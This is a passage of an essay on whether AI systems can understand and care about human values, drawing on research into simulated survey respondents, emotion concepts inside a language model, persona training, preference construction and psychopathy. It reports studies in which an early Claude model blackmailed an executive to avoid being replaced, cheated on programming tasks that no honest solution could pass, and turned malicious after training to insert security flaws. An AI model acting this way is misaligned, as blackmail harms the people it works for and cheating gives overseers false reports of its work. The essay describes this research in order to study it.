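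The first version of Park's study had reported much higher correlations, partly because it calculated them across all of one person's answers. If a twin predicts that the woman cares more about her family than about luxury handbags, it is probably right, but almost anyone's twin would be too. Across many questions, this kind of common knowledge produces a high correlation, but it doesn't raise the score on the measure that Peng and colleagues used.

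Participants in the two studies also had different tasks. Most questions in the General Social Survey concern settled attitudes, which people tend to reveal when they talk about their lives, whereas Peng's participants often had to react to something new.

### Averages, unfamiliar tasks and neglected groups

Errors in predicting individuals' answers can cancel out when the predictions are combined for a group. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested predictions of how many people would choose each answer to a survey question. It measures error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the prediction exactly right. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average error of about 6% on opinion surveys and 3% on a set of new questions. The paper's own system, small enough to run on a laptop, did equally well on the opinion surveys but had an error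 of nearly 5% on the new questions.

A system can make small errors like these without knowing much about how groups differ. On questions held back from its training, the small system had an error of 4.5%, while using the national figure gave 5.6%. But in the opinion surveys, the system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups about 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model that used only demographic facts.

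Many of the twins' errors in Peng's studies went in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out. The twins expressed more trust in people than their human counterparts did, and less objection to targeted online advertising. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they represented did not. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's. Averaged over a whole group, their answers were about as far from the truth as a survey of ten people would be.

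The twins were also weaker on unfamiliar tasks. People tend to stay with whichever option someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably read about the famous experiment. If so, the twins were repeating a published finding and had not learned the tendency well enough to show it elsewhere.

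Peng's twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. This may be fixable. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, simulations given only demographic facts had an accuracy gap of 6.9 percentage points between levels of education. With interviews and survey answers, the gap fell to 2.7 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently people answered the same questions twice. However, both studies covered only American adults, and Park's interviews were all in English, so they give little idea of how well a model would predict people who seldom appear in its training text.

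The errors resemble those people made in the story about Vicki's violin, when they couldn't fully set aside their own knowledge. Peng's twins likewise stayed closer to the model's usual answers than to the answers of the people they represented. This resemblance is weak evidence that the model simulates people by starting from its own way of answering and adjusting too little, because any cautious statistical method also stays close to its starting guess when it has little information. With Opus 5.5 and richer material, Park's simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the model's usual answers only 64% of the time.

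### Text as behaviour and text as a point of view

Researchers disagree about whether a language model has only an outside model of people, because they disagree about what it learns from text.

On one view, text is just a record of behaviour. When a woman writes to her sister that she has forgiven their brother, others can observe this as they can observe her pouring tea. A model trained on billions of sentences has observed far more people than any person has, but it is still an observer. On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to sentences as it does to any other behaviour.

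Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, are sceptical about what models learn from text. They call a system weakly aligned if it acts in accordance with a value without understanding it. For example, a system can protect privacy by following a list of the kinds of personal data it must not disclose. Strong alignment requires a system to understand human values, reason about people's intentions, and represent the effects of actions. Khamassi and colleagues argue that a system needs all three abilities to recognise when a situation threatens a value such as dignity, because nobody can list in advance every way of violating someone's dignity.

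Researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. All three did well on questions that mentioned dignity, such as whether a policeman violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa. The researchers then gave each chatbot four scenarios in which a threat to dignity or well-being was only implicit. They counted one success, two mixed answers and nine failures among the 12 results.

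These chatbots are now old, and four scenarios are a small sample. Language models have since done well at listing the morally relevant features of a case, but in those studies the researchers asked for the list. Khamassi's scenarios tested whether a system detects a threat to someone's dignity when the user has asked about something else. That skill matters more to people who rely on a system for everyday advice, and good lists are only indirect evidence of it.

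Khamassi and colleagues also doubt that a system could learn a value like dignity from descriptions of examples. They say people learn it from conversations, stories, myths and arguments about how to interpret a situation. But much of this is language, and models are trained on a great deal of it. Strong alignment also does not require a system to have feelings or think like a person. Khamassi and colleagues allow that its abilities might be quite unlike ours, so an observer could in principle be strongly aligned.

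Khamassi and colleagues adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. In their version, the person has a dictionary of transitions between words and can produce sensible replies without understanding any of them. The researchers think language models are in a similar position.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to think that a language model is more than such a dictionary. To predict how a worked solution to 347 × 28 continues, the model has to learn something like the method of multiplication, not just which symbols often follow which. To predict a story, it has to represent what the characters believe and want. In the paper's example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The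 model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, which required it to keep track of both David's desire for the job and Linda's ignorance of it.

First-person writing makes the argument stronger. Suppose the woman's letter says, "I meant to ask him about the money, but when I saw his kitchen". To predict the rest well, a model has to work out what she saw there, perhaps an empty fridge, and why she took it as a reason to keep quiet. If Stueber is right that understanding her reason requires re-enacting her thoughts, a model that can do this for new letters has acquired something like a participant's perspective, even though it learned only from text.

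But reconstructing a point of view isn't the same as having it. A novelist can write a murderer's diary without being tempted to kill anyone, and the model that continues the woman's letter can also continue her brother's excuses. It learns a point of view only as far as doing so helps it predict what people write, and people leave out a great deal. Williams's anthropologist also imagines values she doesn't hold, but she has values of her own. A model trained only to predict text has learned many points of view, and none of them is clearly its own. It may therefore know how things look to a participant without being one. The participant's side would have a stronger case if what a model learned about people's feelings also affected its own decisions.

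### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such effects inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "proud", without using the word. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, which they could look for as the model processed other text, or strengthen artificially.

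The patterns respond to what a situation means, even if nobody in it expresses the emotion. In one test, a user says they feel great because Tylenol, a painkiller, has taken away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the pattern for "terrified" became stronger, although the user was still cheerful. This was an easier test than the silent accident videos that misled the patients who can't feel pain, because the message stated the drug and the dose in words.

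The researchers also asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and calculated a rating for each. Helping someone to defraud elderly people scored 583, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. Activities that more strongly activated the pattern for "blissful" tended to have higher ratings, while those that more strongly activated the pattern for "hostile" tended to have lower ones. To test whether the patterns affected the choices, the researchers strengthened them while the model read about some of the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303.

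The patterns also affected more serious decisions. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant at a company learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72%, while slightly strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't simply depend on whether the emotion is pleasant.

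On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. In one case where it cheated, nothing it wrote sounded desperate.

These experiments show that the model's concepts of emotions influence its decisions, often in the way the emotions would influence a person. They don't show that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that their findings don't depend on whether a machine can have experiences. A system that feels desperate and one that only uses the concept of desperation could both blackmail the executive more often.

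The results also show differences from human emotion. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the patterns in Claude mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting record of each character's mood and found no convincing one, though the model can look back at earlier text when needed. The researchers found that Claude uses the same patterns for the user, itself and characters in stories. It distinguishes the current speaker from the other person in the conversation, but they found no special set of patterns for its own emotions.

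According to the simulation theory, people start from their own feelings to understand others, but Claude seems to have done the reverse. It first learned to represent the emotions of people it read about, and later training led it to use the same representations in its own behavior. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI has to begin by modelling something unlike itself. But the resulting knowledge of emotions affects what the model does, so it isn't a detached theory.

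### One character among many

The model that the researchers tested normally speaks as Claude, a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, explain how a model comes to have such a consistent character. It first learns to predict text, which makes it able to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and robots from films. Further training then makes one of these characters, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, the one that normally answers.

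If researchers train a model to put security flaws into programs that users request, it may start to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. One explanation is that someone who secretly sabotages a user's program is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the model more likely to portray the Assistant as malicious. This would also explain why the effect disappears when the users in the training examples ask for flawed code, since a helpful person would provide it too.

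The model in effect infers motives from actions, as people do. This requires normative assumptions, which the model can learn from text where people constantly explain each other's actions.

Evidence from inside models also supports the account. Other researchers have found a pattern of activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists before the second stage of training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find patterns learned from human text easier to interpret than patterns that arise later, so such studies may make models look more human than they are.

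If the Assistant is a character that learned to talk from human beings, its statements about itself are poor evidence that it has experiences. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude has referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and would deliver the goods in person. Models can produce convincing descriptions of grief in the same way they produce these statements. This doesn't prove that they have no experiences, but researchers would need other evidence to find out.

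Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. On one view, the underlying system has no goals of its own and runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program. On another, it is an alien mind that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. A coin-toss experiment shows why it is hard to tell. The researchers wrote a user message that offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, then breaks off before the result. The model had to continue the message rather than reply to it, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the model before Assistant training typically gave both results about equal probability.

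So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Perhaps training changed the whole system's expectations about how conversations go, or the system acquired preferences that don't belong to any one character. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle whether the underlying system has goals of its own. If it has none, the only point of view in an AI assistant is the Assistant's, which comes largely from human writing. If the system is an alien mind playing a part, it could know exactly how a participant would see the woman's quarrel with her brother, and give advice from that point of view, while remaining an observer.

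## Values that people shape by interpreting them

Some philosophers and psychologists think that people partly create their values when they describe them, choose between them or answer questions about them. If so, a value may be indefinite until the person does one of these things, and an observer, human or machine, who tries to identify it earlier will find nothing definite. This obstacle would lie in the people being observed, whereas those discussed so far lie in the observer, which may lack data, feelings or a point of view of its own.

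### Descriptions that change what they describe

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, the philosopher Charles Taylor called human beings self-interpreting animals. He argued that what a situation means to someone depends partly on how they interpret it, and that their interpretation depends on the words they have.

Suppose the woman who lent her brother money has told herself for a month that she is angry with him. Her sister suggests that she is hurt, because he never asked how she was managing without the money. If the woman accepts this, she may stop writing furious messages and start wishing he would call. Her sister described a feeling she already had, but accepting the description also changed the feeling.

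Taylor rejected two simpler accounts. The first is that words for feelings only label feelings that would be the same without them. He replied that a powerful novel can show readers an emotion they had not been aware of, and that nobody can neatly separate getting better at identifying emotions from becoming able to feel them differently. The second is that people feel whatever they think they feel. But people can't make themselves believe just any description, and some that they do accept are self-deceiving. If the sister had said that the woman was secretly delighted about the loan, repeating it would not have made it true.

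Taylor held that people change their behaviour when they adopt an account of themselves that is clearer than their own. An account of the woman could therefore be accurate when her sister gives it and out of date a week later. Astronomers' accounts of planets, by contrast, do not affect how the planets move.

Taylor also thought that exact prediction in human affairs is impossible, partly because nobody can shield them from outside interference. Nobody can shield the weather either, yet forecasters predict it fairly well a few days ahead. His most fundamental reason was that people invent new concepts and then live by them. Before the Reformation, for example, nobody had the general concept of the sacred that scholars now use to compare Catholics with Puritans, so nobody could have predicted Puritanism in adequate terms. This is a better argument, but it concerns changes in whole cultures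 and has less bearing on predicting whether the woman will phone her brother next week.

### Choices that reasons leave open

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) describes another way people shape their values. She discusses a person, here called Leila, who is choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. Law would give Leila the financial security she craves, and philosophy would give her intellectual excitement. Leila has thought about it for months and finds neither career better.

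Chang uses the small-improvement argument to argue that the two careers are not equally good for Leila. Suppose the law firm raises its offer by £1,000 a year. The improved law career is clearly better than the original one, so if the original was as good as philosophy, the improved one must be better than philosophy. But Leila is no closer to a decision, and doesn't think she should be. Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par". They are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but differ so much in the kind of value they have that neither is better and they are not equal.

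A reward function in its usual form can't represent parity, because it gives each career one number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher than the other.

Other philosophers attribute hard choices to ignorance. On their view, one career may be much better for Leila, but she doesn't know which. This would also explain why £1,000 doesn't settle her choice, since it is small compared with how much better one career might be. Her hesitation fits both explanations, so an observer can't tell from it which is right. A machine that had followed thousands of similar careers could reduce her ignorance but could not remove parity. Chang's example of lemon sorbet and apple pie favours parity somewhat. Someone who has just tasted both may find neither tastier and still be undecided after a little whipped cream improves the pie, though they have almost nothing left to find out.

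Chang thinks that when the reasons are on a par, Leila can create a new one by committing herself. If she commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, she gains a new reason to be a philosopher, and philosophy may then be the better career for her. She can also drift, as Chang says many law students do, by taking the law job because it is easiest or would please her parents. Chang considers drifting rational too.

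Chang holds that people can create reasons at will only when their other reasons are on a par, so nobody can will themselves a reason to commit murder. A sceptic could still say that Leila simply makes a decision and then comes to want what she has chosen. Even then, her preference for philosophy would begin with the decision, so nobody could have found it in her beforehand.

### Preferences that depend on the question

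Psychologists have found that people also construct preferences in less considered ways. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where players chose between two bets. One gave them an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave them a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. The players also named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked for more for the riskier one.

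Slovic favours the explanation that people who have to name a price pay more attention to the amounts they could win, because a price is also an amount of money. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as a dinner or a week of free cinema, the rate of preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They considered 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers did eliminate them, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The experiments don't show whether practice helped people discover what they had preferred all along or the penalties made them settle on a preference and stick to it.

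Slovic includes careers among the complex and perhaps unfamiliar options for which people construct preferences, and few people get repeated practice, with feedback, at choosing one. If a friend asks Leila which life she would rather lead, she may think about ideas and say philosophy. She may think about money instead if the friend asks what salary would make up for losing each career, and put a higher price on law, and neither answer is obviously her real preference.

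Such answers can still be predictable. The casino experimenters expected the reversals because they knew how the form of a question affects people. An observer who knows how Leila will be asked may predict her answer well without learning which career she prefers independently of the question's form.

### A correct prediction about a career

Suppose a model has read years of Leila's messages and predicts that she will choose law. Nobody tells her about the prediction, and she takes the law job. If one career was better for her all along, the model may have detected this. If the careers were on a par, the model predicted her choice without detecting that law was better, because that wasn't yet true. The correct prediction also doesn't show whether she made a commitment or drifted into the job. The difference might matter three years later, when a university offers her another place to study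 philosophy. If she committed to financial security, she has a reason to refuse that she would lack if she had drifted.

Now suppose that the model accepts the law job on Leila's behalf. She ends up in the same career and may be spared months of worry, but on Chang's view she has lost an occasion to decide what she stands for. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares people who let AI settle such choices to children who become who their parents want them to be. A *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI reports her view that machines may predict how we would commit, but that their values will diverge from ours if we don't actually commit. For example, the model might record that Leila puts security above excitement and use this to choose her city and her friends, even though she has never committed to that ranking.

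The loss need not be permanent. Leila could commit to law after she starts work, as people sometimes do with careers their families chose. The model's choice would then have affected which commitment she was likely to make, since few people commit to a career they have never begun.

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and pass them back to people. *Human in the Loop!* contrasts this with a career app that only reports how often similar people succeed in each profession and leaves every decision to the user. Chang expects that machines that decide for people will spread whether or not anyone approves of them, so she wants to change how they handle hard choices. *The Parity Model*, a project page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her publicly funded work on such a system. The system will have to distinguish parity from ignorance, which is difficult if both produce the same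 hesitation. In a case like Leila's, needlessly referring the decision to her might do little harm, because she would only have to make a choice that the machine could have made. If courts or hospitals used such a system for thousands of cases, unnecessary referrals would be expensive.

Finally, suppose that the model announces its prediction. Leila might follow it, or choose philosophy to prove it wrong. A sufficiently good model could allow for this. Let f(p) be the probability that she chooses law after hearing the model announce the probability p. The announcement is accurate if

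f(p) = p.

If Leila is mildly suggestible, f(p) might be 0.3 + 0.6p. The model can then announce 0.75 and be right, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. If she is very suggestible, she might choose law with probability 0.9 after hearing any figure above one half, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Announcing either 0.9 or 0.1 would then be accurate. Accuracy alone gives no basis for choosing between them, although announcing 0.9 would probably make her a lawyer and announcing 0.1 would probably make her a philosopher.

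An explanation could influence her more than a number could. If the model's explanation is that she will choose law because she is afraid of ending up as poor as her father, she may start to see her ambition as fear. Taylor's argument applies because the explanation may fit her well enough for her to accept it and still change how she feels about both careers. She might then choose philosophy because she doesn't want fear to govern her life.

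### Recording the reasons behind a preference

AI researchers have begun to respond to these difficulties. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to the common practice of treating preferences as basic, arguing that people construct them from reasons and values. A list of someone's preferences therefore leaves out what produced them. A reward function also assumes that a person can rank every pair of options. The paper suggests representations that can leave some pairs unranked, such as giving an option a range of values or several separate scores. Each of Leila's careers could have one score for security and another for excitement, with no rule for combining them.

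They also point out that it is unclear what satisfying a person's preferences means once those preferences change. They think an AI assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Under these standards, an assistant might tell Leila about the hours junior lawyers work and ask what she would miss about philosophy, but avoid steering her towards the career it expected her to choose. It could do this without knowing what she will eventually want. People would still have to agree on where advice becomes pressure.

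In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose recording the reasons behind people's choices. They observe that when someone puts career before relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. A preference ordering could show that Leila ranks law above philosophy, but not that she wants security so she can support her mother. If her mother inherited a house, a system that knew the reason could work out that law had become less important to Leila.

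Writing values down as ordinary text preserves more of the reasons behind them, but Edelman and colleagues think that text alone has too little structure for reliable reasoning and may mix values with slogans. They want "thick models of value", a name that draws on the term "thick concepts" in philosophy. Such models would restrict what can count as a value and represent how values support one another. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant about health, and the assistant finds out that the user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

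Edelman and colleagues also want these models to distinguish a change in values that someone would endorse after reflection from one produced by manipulation or outside pressure. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems. It also faces Taylor's problem, because a system that asks Leila for her reasons may lead her to find reasons she didn't have before. That could be a benefit, as it often is when a friend asks, but the system would be helping to form the values it records.

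### Learning from someone who is still learning

A more mathematical response allows the person's behaviour to change while the system observes it. In the example from *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, someone tries many genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. The system observes which films the person chooses, but not how rewarding the person finds each one. The paper assumes that the true reward of each option stays the same and that the person gradually learns it.

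How much the system can infer depends on how the person learns. After T choices, the person's regret is

Regret = T × R(a*) − Σ R(aₜ),

where a* is the best option and aₜ is the person's choice at time t. A "no-regret" learner makes mistakes at first, but their average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. A system can do nearly as well as such a person by always assuming that their latest choice is the best option. If the person's total regret is at most f, the system's is at most f + 1. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward function. Someone who has settled on thrillers may reveal very little about whether they prefer westerns to comedies.

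The system can learn more if the person keeps choosing somewhat randomly, according to the noisy-choice rule, and their estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. How often they choose each option then shows roughly how much they like it. As with tea and coffee, though, the system still needs a normative assumption about β, the reliability of the person's choices.

This research fits Leila's case if she spends a summer at a law firm and discovers that contracts bore her, but not if she comes to value security by committing to it. Its mathematics does not include a reward that her own decision creates, so the system would treat her commitment as the discovery of a preference she had always had.

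### Changing people's answers to fit the model

Many AI systems learn a reward function from people who compare two examples of behaviour and say which is better. The system has to assume a rule for how people make these comparisons. Researchers can change the rule to fit people better, or they can influence people to follow it more closely. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

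Participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose that in one clip it collects two coins while driving three steps away from the goal, and in another it drives three steps towards the goal and stops just short of it. Someone who adds up the points so far will prefer the first clip, which totals −1, to the second, which totals −3, but someone who judges how well the vehicle is playing will prefer the second.

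The researchers tried three ways of influencing the comparisons. Showing people the relevant quantity for each clip or training them to follow the chosen rule brought their answers close to that rule. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings. But in a follow-up experiment, people who had learned one of the rules in training did not apply it in a new setting, perhaps because they were tired.

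Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. This distinction is clear in a game, where the points are fixed and anyone can check whether an answer reflects them, but it is much less clear for Leila. If a careers service trains her to judge jobs by lifetime earnings, her answers will become more consistent and a system will predict them better. But she may also begin to care more about earnings, and there is no table of points to show whether the training changed her values or only her answers. Better predictions after such training would be poor evidence that the system had come to understand her.

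### Whether prediction could settle what to endorse

One objection to Taylor and Chang is that they describe ordinary change over time. Interpretations, commitments and questions all have causes and effects, so a good enough model could learn how they change people, including the effects of its own statements.

*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) presents a simple model of this kind. It represents a person's preferences as a point in a space of attributes, which for beer might include hop content. The person tends to choose options near that point. After every choice, the model moves the point and adjusts how much attention each attribute gets, which makes the same choice more likely next time. In a simulation of 10,000 choices, a chooser that began with no preference between two types of option came to strongly prefer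 one because of chance differences in its early choices.

The model also made a surprising prediction about voters. People chose between two candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidates liked cats or dogs. They then became more likely to agree with a political belief that their candidate later revealed, whether left-wing or right-wing.

The wider evidence that choosing changes preferences is mixed. In the classic experiment, people rate some items, choose between two with similar ratings, and rate them all again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) warn that researchers kept using this method after others had exposed a serious flaw. If the first ratings are imprecise, the choice may simply reveal which item the person already preferred. Hornsby and Love cite later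 experiments that avoid this problem and still find an effect, including one in which people chose holiday destinations without seeing what they were. But *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports no significant change after 44 people made blind choices between landscapes, and describes the effect as small.

Even so, the objection is largely right about prediction. Neither Taylor nor Chang shows that machines can't predict how a particular person's values will change, and Chang accepts that they might. But predicting how Leila's values will change doesn't establish which change she ought to endorse. Suppose a model accurately predicts that she will be a contented lawyer at fifty if it encourages her to study law, an equally contented philosopher if it encourages her to study philosophy, and glad of her path in either case. Her future approval then doesn't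 favor either path, and she hasn't yet decided between them.

Approval can also result from manipulation. A recruit to a sect may sincerely endorse what the sect taught them. Edelman and colleagues would ask instead what the person would endorse after further reflection, which a model might also be able to predict. If Leila would choose law after a week alone, after a long talk with her mother and after a year of trying both careers, that is good evidence that law suits her. If she would choose law after talking to her mother but philosophy after a week alone, someone has to judge whether her mother would help her see clearly or pressure her. The model could predict how Leila, her mother and most other people would judge this, but if they disagreed, it would need a reason to favor one judgment over the others.

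## Knowing what people value without caring about it

A model could correctly predict which career Leila would endorse after years of reflection, yet have no tendency to help her pursue it. It might use the prediction only to sell her a course in contract law. Here, a value moves someone if it is one of the things they act for. A swindler who times a false apology uses what he knows about forgiveness, but he acts for money. Being moved in this sense doesn't require feelings, so a machine without any could in principle be moved by a value.

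### Participants and managers

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), distinguished two attitudes towards other people. Someone with the participant attitude reacts to the good or ill will that others show, for example with gratitude or resentment. Someone with the objective attitude sees the other person as a case to understand, treat or control. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of severe depression. People stop resenting what the sufferer does, because they no longer take it as a sign of ill will, and start thinking about treatment. According to an Open University course, some dealings become impossible without the participant's reactions. In Strawson's own example, someone with the objective attitude can fight a person but can't quarrel with them.

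Suppose the brother forgets the woman's birthday a month after borrowing her money. As a participant, she is hurt, tells him so and expects an apology. If she learns that a head injury has damaged his memory, she may put a reminder on his phone instead. She has then taken the objective attitude without becoming hostile, and Strawson thought this attitude could include pity and some kinds of love. She may also know more about her brother than before.

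Strawson held that people can take the objective attitude towards almost anyone for a while, perhaps as relief from the strain of involvement, but can't live that way all the time. A machine might have no other attitude. If such a machine knew that the woman hates being lied to, it would avoid lies she was likely to discover, since they would make her harder to deal with, but her hatred of lies would give it no reason to avoid a lie she would never discover. A friend would have such a reason, even if the friend knew less about her than the machine.

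### Whether full understanding must motivate

One could object that a machine like this doesn't fully understand what is wrong with lying. The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. A boy may know that he was wrong to read his sister's diary because his mother, who is reliable about such things, told him. He understands why if he can explain it in his own words and work out for himself whether it would also be wrong to read a postcard she left on the kitchen table. Language models can do much of this when they answer questions about new moral cases. Hills thinks understanding is important partly because people need it to do the right thing for the right reasons, but someone could have these skills and not use them to decide how to act.

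Philosophers called motivational internalists think that a mind that knew what people value without caring about it would be missing something, because anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it. If a man says it is wrong to deceive his wife, then deceives her whenever it is convenient, without hesitation or regret, we doubt that he means what he says. Externalists reply that he may mean it and not care. They think moral judgements motivate most people only because most people also want to be good.

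Externalists often appeal to the amoralist, an imaginary person who knows the moral rules but does not subscribe to them. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) notes that such a person may be using moral words in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means only "what other people call wrong". Internalists can then say that the amoralist makes no real moral judgements. Severe depression is harder for them to explain, because a depressed man may sincerely think he ought to visit a friend in hospital but feel no inclination to go. Many internalists therefore limit their claim to people who are thinking rationally. That exception doesn't cover a machine with unusual goals, which might pursue them rationally. An internalist has to say that such a machine makes no moral judgements of its own, however well it predicts ours.

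This reply makes motivation part of what "understanding" means. An externalist could accept everything the internalist says about the machine's abilities and disagree only about whether to call them understanding. The dispute matters more for outsiders if lacking motivation leads them to misjudge what is wrong, and people with unusually little concern for others provide some evidence on this.

### Offenders who can sort right from wrong

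Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulativeness and reduced guilt and empathy. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave psychopathic offenders a test, originally designed for children, that asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting another child is not. Blair's psychopathic offenders did not reliably make this distinction between conventional and moral rules. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), illustrate the finding by comparing wearing pyjamas to a restaurant with hitting a waiter there for no reason. Psychopaths will typically judge the two acts equally forbidden.

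Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy. Hitting is wrong largely because it hurts the victim, and a teacher's permission doesn't make it hurt less. Someone who doesn't see another person's pain as a reason not to hit them has no obvious way to tell this rule from a rule about clothes. But the offenders' mistake tended to be saying that no authority could permit either kind of act, whereas people who saw all rules as conventions would be expected to say that an authority could permit both. Blair suggested that the offenders were trying to appear reformed to improve their chances of release. According to Levy, critics replied that the results might equally mean that psychopaths see every rule as moral.

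Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of acts, told them that half were wrong whether or not there was a rule against them, and asked them to say which half. The prisoners' overall level of psychopathy made no difference to how well they did.

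Levy argues that the new test measured something different from Blair's. Blair had asked offenders whether they thought an act was wrong, but the prisoners in 2012 had to say whether most people would think so. An anthropologist can answer the second question about a community whose morality she rejects. Levy calls this knowledge about morality rather than moral knowledge, because nobody can know that an act is wrong without believing it. He predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral demands apply to them if they were asked in the right way and had nothing to gain by their answers.

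Two further results fit this interpretation. Differences in intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, and prisoners who scored higher on the emotional features of psychopathy did somewhat worse. Levy suggests that an intelligent person can pick up the pattern in how others use moral words, and needs their own reactions only where the pattern is unclear. If so, a lack of concern leads to mistakes in only a minority of cases.

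In a study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found various acts acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggested that people with strong psychopathic traits differ from others in both their own standards and their understanding of society's.

Cima and colleagues used moral dilemmas instead of rules to compare 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. The participants read 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would bring a greater benefit, and said whether they would do it. In some, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch that diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In others, it required physical contact, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups approved of impersonal harm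 more often than harm by physical contact, and their answers did not differ significantly. Yet the psychopaths' emotional responses were unusually flat. A stressful task raised cortisol, a stress hormone, in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths.

Cima and colleagues' study is too small to support its firm conclusion that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care. On four of the eleven dilemmas about hurting one person to help others, the psychopaths approved of the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups, but with only 14 psychopaths, such gaps could be due to chance. The researchers also asked "Would you?", which is not quite the same as asking whether an act is wrong. The 2013 study *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found the result given in its title.

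Trolley dilemmas may also be a poor way to detect mistakes in moral judgement. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, a 2015 study of people outside prison, argues that such dilemmas test abstract principles, which someone can apply without responding to the victim's distress. It found that psychopathic traits did affect some judgements about causing distress. The results may also conflict because psychopathy has several components. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 study, found that its four components were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, so a single score can hide differences.

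People with little concern for others seem to know most of what others consider wrong, and to be least reliable about distress. Patients who can't feel pain have similar trouble with injuries that nobody describes or reacts to. A machine could learn from far more examples than any prisoner has met, so it may meet fewer cases with no pattern to follow. The studies give no reason to think it must care about people before it can learn the pattern.

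### The genie that knows what was meant

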